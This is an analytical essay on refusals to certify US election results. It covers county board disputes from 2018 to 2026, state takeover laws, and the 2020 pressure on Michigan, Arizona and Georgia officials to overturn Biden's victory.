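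The best argument for discretion comes from North Carolina's 9th congressional district. In November 2018 the Republican, Mark Harris, led the Democrat, Dan McCready, by 905 votes, and the state board of elections declined to certify the result. Harris had won 61 percent of the mail vote in Bladen County, although registered Republicans had cast only 19 percent of the mail ballots there. State investigators found that McCrae Dowless, an operative for the Harris campaign, had paid people to collect voters' ballots, which state law forbids. Workers testified that they had falsified witness signatures and sometimes filled in votes.

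The board heard several days of sworn testimony in February 2019. Harris himself then called for a new election, and all five members voted to order one. Another Republican, Dan Bishop, won it that September.

An ordinary canvass is poorly suited to finding this kind of fraud, because the ballots were real and belonged to registered voters. If the state board had been required to certify as soon as the totals were final, Harris would have received a certificate of election based partly on tampered ballots. This is a good reason to let some public body stop a certification and investigate.

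That body does not have to be a county board. North Carolina law gave the state board powers that most county boards lack, including the power to take sworn testimony and to order a new election. The new election also returned the decision to the voters, whereas a county's refusal would leave their votes out. However, the district had no representative in Congress for more than eight months. The remedy also depended on agreement between the parties. If the board had split along party lines and Harris had objected, its order would have looked much more like Louisiana's in 1876.

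### Georgia's "reasonable inquiry" rule

Officials in Georgia tried to win this kind of discretion for county boards. Julie Adams and Michael Heekin, Republican appointees to Fulton County's five-member election board, voted in March 2024 against certifying the presidential primary. They said they first needed to review chain-of-custody documents. The other three members outvoted them. The county's elections director had found no disruptions and had invited Adams to watch part of the reconciliation.

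In May, Adams sued the board and the director, arguing that she could refuse to certify until they gave her the data she wanted to investigate. About a week later, she abstained from the vote to certify that month's primary. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in September on procedural grounds, and she filed a new version three days later.

On October 14, 2024, the Fulton County Superior Court ruled that Georgia officials responsible for certifying elections may not refuse or abstain "under any circumstance." The court said that if they were free to "play investigator, prosecutor, jury, and judge," they could silence voters based on their own private judgment. Adams certified the 2024 general election but called it "absolutely ridiculous" that a court had ordered her to vote yes. The county's commissioners declined to reappoint her in May 2025. By June 2025, she had lost three cases and appealed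 one.

Heekin took the same idea to the State Election Board, which makes rules for the counties. He proposed to define certifying as attesting, "after reasonable inquiry," that the canvass was complete and the results were "a true and accurate accounting of all votes cast." The phrase about accurate results closely matches the federal Election Assistance Commission's description of certification, so the important change was adding the inquiry. Three of the state board's five members adopted the rule in August 2024, a few days after Trump praised the three at a rally as "pit bulls fighting for honesty, transparency and victory."

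The rule had some appeal, because people who sign a statement should have some basis for believing it. But it did not define an inquiry, limit its length or specify what a member could do if the answers were unsatisfactory, so a member could have kept asking questions until the deadline passed. The Superior Court struck the rule down because it inserted "an additional and undefined" step that conflicted with the statute, and the Georgia Supreme Court upheld that finding in 2025.

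Karalunas estimates that a successful refusal to certify in Fulton County could have disenfranchised 52,899 Black voters in the low-turnout May 2024 primary, nearly 15 percent of all Black voters who took part statewide.

### When refusers had the votes

Adams and Heekin never had a majority on their board. In the six cases below, enough officials refused to certify, or promised to refuse, that they could block certification.

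| Board | Vote | What ended the dispute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayne County, Michigan, November 2020 | 2–2 | Both opponents changed their votes at the same meeting | A few hours |
| Otero County, New Mexico, June 2022 | 3–0 against | The state supreme court ordered certification, which then passed 2–1 | 4 days |
| Cochise County, Arizona, November 2022 | Two of three supervisors refused | A county judge ordered certification | 3 days past the deadline |
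| Delta County, Michigan, May 2024 | 2–2 | State officials sent a warning letter, and the board then certified 4–0 | 3 days |
| Washoe County, Nevada, July 2024 | 3–2 against | The state sued and the district attorney warned of criminal charges, and the board then certified 4–1 | 7 days |
| Waynesboro, Virginia, November 2024 | Two members announced a refusal in advance | A judge ordered them to certify | None |

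In Wayne County, which includes Detroit, the two Republicans on the board, Monica Palmer and William Hartmann, pointed to precincts where the number of ballots did not match the number of voters. The mismatches in Detroit came to a few hundred votes, while Biden had won the county by more than 330,000. After hours of angry public comment, Palmer and Hartmann agreed to certify. Trump then called and pressed them not to sign the official statement of votes. They left without signing it and tried the next day to take back their votes, but state law did not allow that.

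New Mexico law would have let the commissioners in Otero County decline to certify if they had found a specific problem. According to ProPublica, they cited only already debunked claims about hacked voting machines. One of them, Couy Griffin, referred to his "gut feeling." The secretary of state went straight to the state supreme court, and after its order two commissioners voted to certify, while Griffin still voted no.

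Cochise County, a rural county on the Mexican border, missed Arizona's certification deadline. The Christian Science Monitor's *Election certification stumbles in rural Arizona counties* (2022) described pressure from prominent Republicans to reject a count in which Democrats had won the races for governor and U.S. senator. One supervisor, Tom Crosby, disputed that the county's voting machines were properly certified, although state officials had assured the board that they were. The secretary of state and a group of voters sued on the day of the deadline. On December 1 a judge ordered the board to certify the results, and it did so that day, though Crosby stayed away from the vote. If the state had left out the votes of Cochise, which leans Republican, a Republican would have lost a U.S. House seat.

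Washoe County is an example of an unplanned refusal. Local officials had already dealt with printing errors on some ballots for the June 2024 primary, and a wealthy activist, Robert Beadles, had paid for recounts in races that the errors did not affect. The recounts confirmed the results, but the commission still had to certify them. At the hearing, a hostile crowd spent hours making allegations, including one about Serbian interference with voting machines.

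Two of the five commissioners had voted against certification before. Clara Andriola, a recent appointee, was unsure whether she was allowed to. She asked the assistant district attorney, who wrongly told the commissioners that they did not have to vote yes or no: "You vote your conscience." Andriola voted no, helping to reject the results of a primary she had won by nearly 19 points. She learned of the mistake that evening, but the commission did not meet again for a week. Once it had certified the results, the state supreme court dismissed the secretary of state's petition as moot.

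In Delta County, Michigan, voters had recalled three commissioners with 72, 72 and 73 percent of the vote. Two Republican canvassers thought the figures were suspiciously close and wanted a hand count of all 4,500 ballots. The recall's organizers had targeted all three commissioners for firing a county administrator, and most people who objected to that decision probably voted to remove all three, which would explain the similar percentages. The clerk had also tested the machines several times. The canvassers relented a day after the state wrote to remind them of the law.

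A month before the 2024 election, the two officials in Waynesboro, Virginia, told a court that they would certify only if they could count the ballots by hand, because they believed the machines might contain secret programming. Virginia generally does not allow hand counts. Five voters asked for a writ of mandamus, and after a full hearing a judge granted it the day before the election. The officials signed but wrote their objections beside their names. This is a fair way to protest because it records the disagreement and still lets the votes count. Mittelstadt (2024) reported in *California County Board Members Fight Election Certification After Raising Election Integrity Issues* that three supervisors in Shasta County, California, did much the same in 2024 when they declared results "under duress."

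Robert Froman, a canvasser in Kalamazoo County, Michigan, told a reporter that he would not certify the 2024 election if it unfolded as 2020 had. Two voters and the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan sued before there were any results to certify. They dropped the case a week later, when he signed an affidavit promising to follow the law.

### The refusers who lost the vote

Most refusals never reached a judge, because the other members of the board outvoted the refuser. In June 2022 one commissioner in Sandoval County, New Mexico, voted against certifying, and that November one commissioner did so in Washoe County and another in Nye County, Nevada. All three lost 4–1.

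Two Republicans on the board in Surry County, North Carolina, refused to certify because a federal judge had struck down the state's voter identification law, an objection unrelated to the count. One of them, Tim DeHaan, conceded that the county had run the election according to the law but said that "the law is not right." He eventually joined the three Democrats in certifying. The state board removed both men from office in 2023.

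Certification can also stall without a majority voting against it. In Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, polling places ran short of ballot paper in November 2022, and the board deadlocked when one Democrat abstained. He voted to certify two days later, after looking into the matter.

The longest delay came from a dispute that was partly about which ballots the law required counties to count. Three Pennsylvania counties left undated mail ballots out of the totals they certified for the May 2022 primary, and the state did not obtain a court order to include them until August. Judges can rule quickly when the only question is whether officials must certify, but they take longer when they first have to decide which ballots belong in the total.

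Karalunas counts more than 30 officials in nine states who refused to certify up to June 2025, which looks like a minimum. Her nine states do not include Nevada, although Washoe County is her leading example. A newspaper count that she cites found at least 19 refusers in Georgia alone, and the cases in this section bring the total to about 40. She also finds that courts or state officials compelled certification every time. This fits Otero and Cochise but overstates their role elsewhere. In Georgia and Colorado, the refusers failed because they did not have enough votes.

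Officials who refused to certify have seldom been punished. ProPublica reviewed ten refusals from 2022 and found in early 2023 that state election authorities had not pursued official consequences for most of them. New Mexico's secretary of state, for instance, decided against further punishment after receiving Otero County's results.

Arizona went further when its attorney general's office charged both Cochise supervisors with conspiracy and interference with an election officer. In 2024 the state's court of appeals held that legislative immunity, which protects lawmakers from prosecution over how they vote, does not cover officials who fail to certify. One of the two, Peggy Judd, pleaded guilty that year to a misdemeanor and received probation.

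Richard Hasen, an election law professor, told ProPublica that a lack of sanctions invites more serious rule-breaking. Derek Muller, another law professor, prefers to let courts replace an official who refuses to certify, which he calls the "least invasive process." He also sees a danger that people with the power to remove officials could use it against political opponents. Prosecution carries some of the same danger, but prosecutors have to prove a crime to a jury. Neither removal nor prosecution helps much on the day of a deadline, when the state mainly needs someone to sign the certification.

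### Taking the decision to the state

Karalunas recommends four changes to state law and court procedure:

- State in the statute that certification is a ministerial, nondiscretionary duty, and that boards must proceed without delay.
- Give certification cases a faster path through the courts.
- Authorize state officials to finish the job if a county will not.
- Let voters sue to compel certification.

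The clearer wording would have helped Andriola, who had little time to check the advice she received. It would do less to stop someone like Griffin, who voted against certification after a supreme court had told him what the law was. A few states have faster procedures. Nevada's supreme court normally keeps election cases for itself, and Pennsylvania's shortened its appeal deadlines before the 2024 presidential election. Voters' suits are most useful before an election, when candidates may not want to spend campaign money on a lawsuit and state officials may be waiting to see what happens. Voters brought the cases in Waynesboro and Kalamazoo.

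State takeover is the biggest change because it removes the need for a lawsuit. Michigan's version grew out of the dispute in Wayne County. In 2022 voters amended the state constitution to make certification the "ministerial, clerical, nondiscretionary duty" of each board and each individual member. Canvassers must base certification solely on the returns and any corrections to them. The wording about individual members matters because two no votes can deadlock one of Michigan's evenly split county boards.

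The legislature then spelled out what follows if a county board fails to certify:

1. The county board must immediately deliver all its records of the election to the secretary of the Board of State Canvassers.
2. The state board must meet immediately, make the necessary determinations and certify the county's results.
3. The entire county board, and any county staff whose help is necessary, must be present the whole time.
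4. The county pays all the costs, including the state officials' travel, lodging and meals.

Colorado's Election Security Act of 2022 requires the secretary of state to certify a county's results if the county misses the deadline.

The evidence that takeover laws deter refusals is encouraging but limited. Delta County's canvassers backed down one day after the state warned them of the consequences, as the law's supporters would expect. But Wayne County's canvassers backed down within hours in 2020, before the law existed, so other pressures can have the same effect.

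A takeover law also shifts the risk of refusal to state officials. Michigan's state board is split evenly between the parties, as the county boards are, and one of its Republicans abstained from certifying the presidential result in 2020. In Colorado, a single elected official would decide. Karalunas therefore recommends binding state officials to the same mandatory duty and keeping court action available. With those limits, a takeover gives state officials little opportunity to falsify a result. The county has usually published its totals by then, and the precincts have their poll tapes, so anyone could see if the state certified a different number.

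### November 2026

Certification went more smoothly after the 2026 midterms than many officials had feared. No Arizona county tried to avoid certifying, according to KJZZ's *Arizona’s leaders certify midterm results. Counties don't claim fraud* (2026), and the state canvassed all 15 counties' results on November 23. Michigan's county and state boards all certified as well.

Utah's certification was a better test of partisan loyalty. The four members of its state canvassing board are all Republicans, and the results cost their party its supermajority in the state House. Several Republicans, including the former state representative Phil Lyman, had asked Lieutenant Governor Deidre Henderson to postpone certification. They wanted an investigation of the voting equipment, the ballot paper stock and other matters.

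Henderson answered that the board's task was to compute the vote and that it had "no other statutory duty or obligation to look into anything else," as KSL's *Utah board votes unanimously to certify the midterm election results* reported. She said several Republican secretaries of state elsewhere had received similar requests. The state auditor's office did review the numbers to make sure they matched, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah's Board of Canvassers certifies the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). This special review addressed the part of the complaint about the totals without delaying the vote.

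In Texas, the Potter County Republican Party sued the county's elections administrator in federal court on October 27, a week before the election. It wanted officials to count every paper ballot in the federal races by hand before final certification, and it asked the judge to treat the administrator as the representative of county election officials across the state. The party feared that hackers, foreign governments or artificial intelligence could alter the machine count. Its *Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) cited federal intelligence assessments and voting machine parts made in China.

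On November 14 the plaintiffs changed their main argument, claiming that counties treated voters unequally by investigating discrepancies differently. They also added a new plaintiff, Alexander Hale, who had just lost a race for Congress by roughly 70 percent to 27. They pointed to preliminary mismatches between voter records and ballot totals, including one of more than 4,000 ballots in Harris County, according to Rivas (2026), in *Trump-appointed judge tosses Texas GOP lawsuit seeking to block election certification*.

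Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, a Trump appointee, dismissed the case on November 24, less than two weeks before the state's certification deadline. He found that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown a concrete injury of their own. The fear of hacking was "speculation layered on speculation," he wrote, and Hale had not run in Potter County. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the plaintiffs may sue again (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). The judge did not rule on whether Texas audits its machines well enough. A plaintiff with evidence that a miscount had affected a race would have a much better chance of getting a ruling on that question.

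A second Texas case concerned a candidate's eligibility. Ericka Lomick, a Democrat, won a state House seat by 810 votes although she had suspended her campaign over an old felony conviction. The loser, Alan Blaylock, asked the Texas Supreme Court to block any certificate declaring her the winner, according to Texas Public Radio's *Republican candidate asks Texas Supreme Court to block election of Democrat* (2026). The county's commissioners had canvassed the votes on November 13 and made no finding on her eligibility. They acted properly, because their job was to establish how many votes she had received. Under the state constitution, the Texas House normally judges the eligibility of its own members.

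The only reported refusals by officials in November 2026 came from Colorado, where Republicans on the canvass boards of Arapahoe, Boulder, Douglas, El Paso, Gunnison and Jefferson counties declined to certify. They could not block certification, which requires only a majority of the board. A Colorado canvass board consists of a Democrat, a Republican and the county clerk, plus an unaffiliated voter in some counties, according to Real Vail's *Eagle County canvass board member joins others voting not to certify* (2024). The secretary of state certified the statewide results on November 27, according to KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026).

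The refusers' reasons varied. Boulder's Republicans added another complaint to Brown's, that the post-election audit had covered only races with wide margins. Rich Wyatt, the party chair in Jefferson County, said he had been unable to get an answer to a question, but did not say what it was. Robert Downey of Arapahoe County gave no public reason. He had also refused after the June primary, when he said, "I don't need to give you an answer." *Local Colorado officials won't certify midterms, showing denialism's hold on GOP* (Hausmann, 2026) reports that Republicans who refused said they had no proof of vulnerabilities.

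In some of these counties, members refuse habitually, for reasons that have little to do with the particular election. The Colorado Sun (2026) found that Boulder's Republican members have often declined to certify since at least 2012, and the practice spread after 2020. In November 2023 the state party's election security committee circulated a letter urging counties to refuse. A year later, members in seven counties voted no because the secretary of state's office had accidentally posted some voting equipment passwords online. One of them, Richard Walker of Archuleta County, added that his own clerk's office had done "an excellent job." Five of the six counties where members refused in November 2026 had also had refusals after the June primary.

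Candice Stutzriem, a board member in El Paso County, Colorado, refused to certify the June primary, though her board certified it. She wrote that complying with the relevant state statute "provides insufficient grounds to certify this election." News from Underground's *El Paso County, CO Board Member Refuses to Certify Primary Election* reviewed the county's reports and found that its 165,793 ballots reconciled and that the audit had turned up no discrepancies. Stutzriem was asking for a standard that the law does not set and that no records could have met.

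Colorado's three-seat boards handle such protests better than Michigan's evenly split ones, but the protests still do harm. Molly Fitzpatrick, the Boulder County clerk, called the latest one a "political stunt" that insulted the hundreds of election judges from both parties who had worked on the count. Amanda Gonzalez, the Jefferson County clerk, said that neither party had raised concerns about the results' legitimacy. Gonzalez becomes Colorado's secretary of state in 2027 and will then have to certify the results for any county that misses its deadline.

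## State officials in 2020: what they were asked to do and what their refusals achieved

As counties certified the 2020 presidential election, Donald Trump turned to state officials in his effort to reverse his defeat. The House committee that investigated the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol estimated that Trump and his inner circle made at least 200 attempts to pressure or condemn state and local officials in the two months after the election. *I Just Want to Find 11,780 Votes*, a chapter of the committee's final report, lists 68 meetings, calls or text messages, 18 public remarks and 125 social media posts.

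Five Republicans held especially important posts, and none of them did what Trump wanted. They were Aaron Van Langevelde of Michigan's state canvassing board, Arizona House speaker Rusty Bowers, Arizona governor Doug Ducey, Georgia governor Brian Kemp and Georgia secretary of state Brad Raffensperger.

In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Initial Findings Report*, House Republicans later accused the committee of presenting "uncorroborated, cherry-picked evidence." The accusation is weaker in the case of these five men, because the main evidence about them is a recorded phone call, their own public statements and the sworn testimony of a Republican who had campaigned for Trump.

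### The electoral arithmetic

Biden won 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232, and a candidate needed 270 to win. Moving 37 electoral votes from Biden to Trump would have produced a 269–269 tie. Trump's lawyers concentrated on six states that Biden had carried: Pennsylvania (20 electoral votes), Georgia (16), Michigan (16), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6). Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin together had 37, and Biden's margins in those three states totaled fewer than 43,000 votes.

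| Change to the real result | Biden | Trump | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 306 | 232 | Biden |
| Georgia and Arizona reversed | 279 | 259 | Biden |
| Pennsylvania and Georgia reversed | 270 | 268 | Biden |
| Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin reversed | 269 | 269 | The House decides |
| Georgia, Michigan and Nevada reversed | 268 | 270 | Trump |
| Michigan appoints no electors | 290 | 232 | Biden |
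| All six states except Nevada appoint none | 233 | 232 | Biden |
| All six states appoint none | 227 | 232 | Trump |

Reversing the results in any two of the six states would have left Biden president. Of the 20 possible combinations of three states, eleven would have elected Trump, three would have produced a tie and six would still have elected Biden. After a tie, the House of Representatives chooses the president, with one vote for each state's delegation, and Republicans controlled most delegations.

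The last three rows of the table cover states that appoint no electors. In a November 10 note for Trump, former House speaker Newt Gingrich suggested that Republican legislatures could decline to send electors, which he expected would leave the choice to the House. But the Constitution requires a majority of the electors "appointed," so on the natural reading, a state that appoints none also lowers the number needed to win. Withholding electors would then have worked only if all six states had done it.

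Governors were a further obstacle. Under the Electoral Count Act of 1887, the law then in force, if a state sent two slates of electors and the House and Senate disagreed about which to accept, Congress was to count the one the governor had certified. Democrats controlled the House, so in practice a Trump slate needed a governor's signature. Of the six states, only Georgia and Arizona had Republican governors. If Kemp and Ducey had both signed for Trump, he would still have lost, 279 electoral votes to 259.

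### Michigan: Aaron Van Langevelde

Michigan's Board of State Canvassers met on November 23 to vote on certifying Biden's victory by about 154,000 votes. All 83 counties had already certified their results (ClickOnDetroit, *Live stream Michigan Board of State Canvassers to meet on election certification*, 2020). Norman Shinkle, one of the two Republicans on the evenly split board, abstained, citing "serious problems" with voting in Detroit (The Washington Times, 2020). Certification therefore depended on Van Langevelde, the other Republican.

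He was a lawyer for state House Republicans and an adviser to their speaker, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan certifies Nov. 3 election results in 3-0 vote* (2020). The national and state Republican Party chairs had asked for a delay. The Associated Press reported that allies of Trump and of John James, who had lost the U.S. Senate race, wanted two weeks to audit Wayne County. That delay would have ended on December 7, a week before presidential electors were to vote.

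Van Langevelde told a lawyer helping James that the board had "no authority to request an audit, to delay or block certification," according to Detour Detroit's *Michigan election results certified by Board of State Canvassers*. He wanted an audit and hoped somebody would investigate any claims of fraud, but he thought the board could not delay certification for either. He voted with the two Democrats to certify. States United, an advocacy group, had interpreted the law the same way in *Michigan Law Is Clear* (2020), published the day before the meeting.

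If he had abstained or voted no, the board would have deadlocked. State law required it to finish by December 13, 40 days after the election and the day before the electors met. The state's courts, which had long treated canvassers' work as ministerial, would have had almost three weeks to order the board to certify. The governor, Gretchen Whitmer, was a Democrat who would have certified Biden's electors once the board had acted.

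A deadlock could still have done harm if the legislature had used it as an excuse to choose electors itself. Trump had invited the legislature's Republican leaders to the White House on November 20. The House speaker, Lee Chatfield, later told the January 6 Select Committee that Trump had urged them to "have some backbone and do the right thing," which he took to mean overturning the result by naming Trump's electors. The Senate leader, Mike Shirkey, told Trump that he had lost and that he would not break Michigan law. Both men said publicly that they would follow the normal process. Trump's allies would have needed Van Langevelde to refuse to certify and then the legislature to intervene, which its leaders had already declined to do.

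### Arizona: Rusty Bowers and Doug Ducey

In Arizona the pressure began in Maricopa County, where more than half of the state's voters live. State Republican Party chair Kelli Ward told Clint Hickman, chairman of the county's board of supervisors, "We need you to stop the counting." On November 20 she asked two other supervisors to delay certification. The board, which had four Republicans and one Democrat, questioned officials for about two hours and then voted unanimously to certify the results.

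Trump and his lawyer Rudy Giuliani called Bowers on a Sunday in late November, according to Bowers's sworn testimony in the January 6 Select Committee's *Hearing on the January 6th Investigation* (2022). They first wanted him to hold an official hearing on fraud. When he asked what it would be for, Giuliani said he had heard of a legal theory that would let Arizona replace Biden's electors.

Bowers asked for the names of the dead people and illegal immigrants who had supposedly voted. Trump told Giuliani to provide them, but Giuliani never did. Bowers also asked whether any state had done such a thing before, and Giuliani said he didn't think so. Bowers refused both requests, saying the second would break his oath. Giuliani met Bowers and other Republican legislators in Phoenix on December 1, and Bowers remembered him saying, "We've got lots of theories; we just don't have the evidence."

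Trump disputes part of this, saying on the day of the hearing that Bowers had told him the election was rigged. Bowers testified that this was false. No recording settles the matter, but Bowers's account of the request matches what Giuliani's team was saying publicly. On November 30, Giuliani told Arizona legislators at a Phoenix hotel that the state's conduct gave them "a perfect reason to take over" the election.

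Arizona House Speaker Rusty Bowers could hold a hearing, but only the governor or two-thirds of the members could call the legislature into session. Republicans held the House 31 to 29, so a single defection would have defeated a resolution for Trump even if Bowers had supported it. His agreement would mainly have given the fraud claims an official hearing, and without it Giuliani presented them in a hotel ballroom.

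Ducey had more formal power, since he could call a special session and he signed the certificate naming Arizona's electors. He signed it on camera on November 30, and during the ceremony he silenced his phone when it played "Hail to the Chief," the president's anthem. He later confirmed that the caller was Trump and that he had called back, but said Trump had not asked him to withhold certification. The committee could not establish whether that was true.

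Trump made his wishes plainer in public that evening, when he accused Ducey of "rushing to put a Democrat in office," and Giuliani called for a special session. Ducey replied that he had sworn to uphold the law, and that certification had opened a five-day window in which anyone with credible evidence could contest the result in court. Trump's side lost every case it brought in Arizona.

If Ducey had refused to sign, the canvass would still have been complete, because the secretary of state, Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, certified it at the same ceremony. A court could have ordered him to issue the electors' certificate. Calling a special session would have been more dangerous because it would have given the legislature a way to name a second slate of electors, but the legislature could not have done so without the House, which Bowers led.

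### Georgia before the electors voted: Brian Kemp

Georgia certified Biden's win on November 20, and Kemp signed the certificate naming the electors. On the morning of December 5, Trump called Kemp and discussed a special session of the legislature. Kemp had the power to call one, and Republicans controlled both chambers. The state certified Biden's win again on December 7, after a recount that Trump had requested.

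Kemp said he supported an audit of voters' signatures and had already called for one. The next day he and the lieutenant governor, Geoff Duncan, rejected a special session to choose electors. They explained that Georgia had given the choice to its voters by statute in the 1960s, and that the legislature could substitute another method only if the state had been unable to hold the election on the date set by federal law. They said courts would immediately block any attempt to change the rules after the election, and the state would face a long legal fight.

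Trump's call to Kemp is much less famous than his call to Raffensperger, but Kemp's agreement could have achieved more, because the electors had not yet voted and federal law favored the slate certified by the governor. Even if Kemp had agreed, at least 91 of Georgia's 180 representatives and 29 of its 56 senators would have had to vote for Trump's electors. David Ralston, the speaker of the Georgia House, told Trump on December 7 that a special session would be "very much an uphill battle."

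The plan still depended on Kemp in January. On January 3 Trump met with the leaders of the Justice Department and pressed them to send Georgia a letter falsely claiming that the department had found "significant concerns" about the election. The letter would have urged Kemp and the legislature's leaders to convene a session. Trump gave up the idea after senior officials threatened to resign.

### Electors without a state behind them

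On December 14 the electors met in their states and confirmed Biden's victory. In seven states Biden had won (the six and New Mexico), groups of Republicans also met, signed certificates for Trump and sent them to Washington. No governor, legislature or court had appointed them. Michigan's Democratic attorney general, Dana Nessel, referred the 16 in her state to federal prosecutors, as Michigan Public's *MI AG asking federal prosecutors to investigate whether fake electors broke law* (2022) reported. She later charged them herself, but a judge dismissed the case in 2025.

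Their defenders point to Hawaii in 1960. Three Democratic electors voted there during a recount, although the governor had certified the Republicans. Kennedy then won the recount, the governor certified his electors, and Congress counted their votes. A losing party that still has a serious case in court can reasonably want its electors to vote on the required day, so that their votes can count if it later wins. The Republican certificates from Pennsylvania and New Mexico in 2020 were worded to apply only if the signers turned out to be the lawful electors.

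Georgia's Republicans could make a version of this argument, because a Trump lawsuit was still pending. But no court ruled that Trump had won any of the seven states, and his lawyers wanted Congress or Vice President Mike Pence to use the certificates anyway. Hawaii's Democrats, by contrast, had waited for the recount and the governor's certification. The 2020 certificates needed a state authority's endorsement, and none had given it by January.

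### The call to Brad Raffensperger

Trump reached Raffensperger on January 2, 2021, after at least 18 attempts. Raffensperger had been avoiding him because Trump's campaign was suing the state. Georgia had already certified its result on November 20 and again on December 7, and its electors had voted on December 14. The state had counted its presidential ballots three times, including once fully by hand. GBH's *Trump on tape presses Ga. official to find him votes* (2021) gives the final margin as 11,779 votes.

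CNN's *Read the full transcript and listen to Trump's audio call* covers the whole conversation of about an hour. Trump said he had won Georgia by hundreds of thousands of votes and listed supposed frauds. He then said, "I just want to find 11,780 votes," one more than Biden's margin. He also told Raffensperger that there was nothing wrong with saying "you've recalculated." He claimed that Georgia officials were ignoring crimes and called this "a big risk to you and to Ryan, your lawyer," meaning Ryan Germany, the office's general counsel.

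Raffensperger and Germany answered the claims one by one. Trump claimed that nearly 5,000 dead people had voted, and Raffensperger said investigators had found two. Trump's side also cited thousands of voters who had moved out of Georgia, but Germany said every one his office had checked had moved back legitimately, often years earlier. When Trump said workers at a counting center in Atlanta had scanned ballots three times, Raffensperger replied that an audit had disproved it and that his office had to stand by its numbers.

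Trump's defenders read the call as a request to look for illegal votes that he sincerely believed existed. This reading has some support, because one of his lawyers, Kurt Hilbert, proposed that the two sides examine 24,149 votes he considered illegal and offered to accept proof that the figure was wrong. But an honest review cannot start with a required margin, and Trump named the total he wanted in advance. He also asked for a review by "people that want to find answers" and warned of criminal liability if the officials did not act. A Georgia grand jury indicted him in 2023 partly over the call, but a new prosecutor dropped the case in 2025, so no trial jury decided whether the call was a crime.

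Hilbert's number also could not have shown that Trump won, because nobody could know which candidate the disputed voters had chosen. Removing 24,149 votes would have erased Biden's lead only if more than 74 percent of them were for Biden. At most, such a finding could have persuaded a judge that the result was in doubt, which might have led to a new election.

Raffensperger had little legal power left by January. He could have announced a new total, but it would have contradicted the counties' certified returns and three earlier counts, and the paper ballots were still in storage. He could not recall Biden's electors or sign for new ones. A statement of agreement from him would still have helped Trump by giving the Republican certificate of December 14 its first support from a responsible state official, four days before Congress met. His decision to certify on November 20 mattered more,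 because a refusal then could have held up all of Georgia's votes.

### Which refusals were decisive

Trump would not have become president if only one of these five men had agreed. Each would have needed other people in his own state to go along, and Trump needed to reverse the results in at least three states. The following table leaves out the courts, which could have stepped in at every stage.

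| Official | Electoral votes at stake | Who else would have had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Van Langevelde | 16 | Majorities in both chambers, and Congress over Whitmer's objection |
| Bowers | 11 | Ducey, and majorities in both chambers |
| Ducey | 11 | Majorities in both chambers, including Bowers's |
| Kemp | 16 | Majorities in both chambers |
| Raffensperger, in January | 16 | Kemp or the legislature, and Congress |

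For the legislatures of Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin to appoint Trump electors, at least 234 legislators would have had to vote for it: 120 in Georgia, 47 in Arizona and 67 in Wisconsin. Kemp and Ducey would have had to call special sessions in Georgia and Arizona. Wisconsin's Democratic governor, Tony Evers, had certified Biden's electors, so Congress or Pence would also have had to choose the legislature's slate over his. Switching all three states would have produced only a tie in the Electoral College.

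Kemp's refusal was probably the most important of the five. He was the only one who could call a special session of a legislature in which his party had comfortable majorities, and he could then have certified the electors it chose. Ducey had the same powers but a much less dependable legislature. Van Langevelde's vote prevented a serious delay, though the courts could probably have ended one.

The committee concluded that the plan failed "but only barely," although it fell far short of the signatures it needed. The committee's view is more plausible if officials influenced one another. A finding of fraud by Raffensperger would have given nervous Republicans elsewhere something to cite, as would the Justice Department's letter. Nearly 300 legislators from contested states reportedly joined a briefing with Trump on January 2, and more than 100 signed a letter asking Pence to delay the count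 by 12 days. But signing a letter is a much smaller step than voting to replace electors, and no legislative chamber in the six states voted to do that.

Trump's lawyers claimed that Vice President Pence could reject electoral votes or postpone the count on his own authority, which would have bypassed every governor and legislature. The claim had very little legal support, and Pence refused. But it was the only part of the plan in which one person's agreement might have been enough to put the presidency in doubt.

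### Why they refused

Bowers's testimony is the best evidence that personal character mattered. He had wanted Trump to win, and he said that his faith taught him the Constitution was divinely inspired. Van Langevelde and Shinkle make an even better comparison, because they belonged to the same party and sat on the same board with the same returns in front of them. Only one voted yes, so the law cannot be the whole explanation. (Shinkle may have found it easier to abstain if he expected his colleague to supply the third vote.)

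Van Langevelde also faced consequences for his choice. The Michigan Republican Party did not nominate him for another term, according to PolitiFact's *New GOP canvassers who embrace election lies*. AlterNet's *Michigan Republican Party seeks to replace GOP board member* (2021) quotes his reply that his "conscience is clear." Pennsylvania's Senate majority leader, Kim Ward, said that if she had opposed a letter asking Congress to object to the state's votes, "I'd get my house bombed tonight."

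The officials mostly explained their refusals by saying that the law did not allow what they were asked to do. Van Langevelde said that his board lacked the authority to wait, and Kemp said that a special session could not choose electors. Pennsylvania's legislative leaders told Trump's team that their state's constitution prohibited changing the rules after an election. Several of the officials had support from lawyers. Jake Corman, who led the Pennsylvania Senate, offered to put Giuliani in touch with his lawyers, and Giuliani called them "terrible."

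A legal limit tells officials what to do, and it also makes it easier to refuse a president of their own party, because they can say "I can't" instead of "I won't." They still have to care whether that answer is true. In *Election Law and Election Subversion* (2022), law professor Lisa Manheim defines election subversion narrowly, as exploiting a breakdown in the rule of law to install a candidate. People who attempt it invoke legal principles while relying on others not to enforce them. She argues that explaining the law, however well, is unlikely to persuade someone with little loyalty to it.

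The prospect of court review can be a reason to refuse a request or to go along with it. Kemp expected judges to block a special session and treated that as a reason not to call one. John Eastman, a lawyer advising Trump, urged Bowers on January 4 to hold a vote to decertify the electors and "let the court sort it out." An official who accepts Eastman's reasoning can do something plainly illegal and rely on a judge to stop it, but if the judge is slow or wrong, the illegal act may stand.

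A less flattering explanation for the refusals is that the officials had little to gain from helping Trump. In Michigan, Biden's lead of 154,000 votes left almost no chance that an audit would change the winner. Officials in Georgia and Arizona also refused, though the margins there were only about 12,000 and 10,000 votes, but neither state could decide the election alone. A governor who helped Trump would have risked his reputation, and perhaps prosecution, for a plan that also needed officials in two other states to cooperate.

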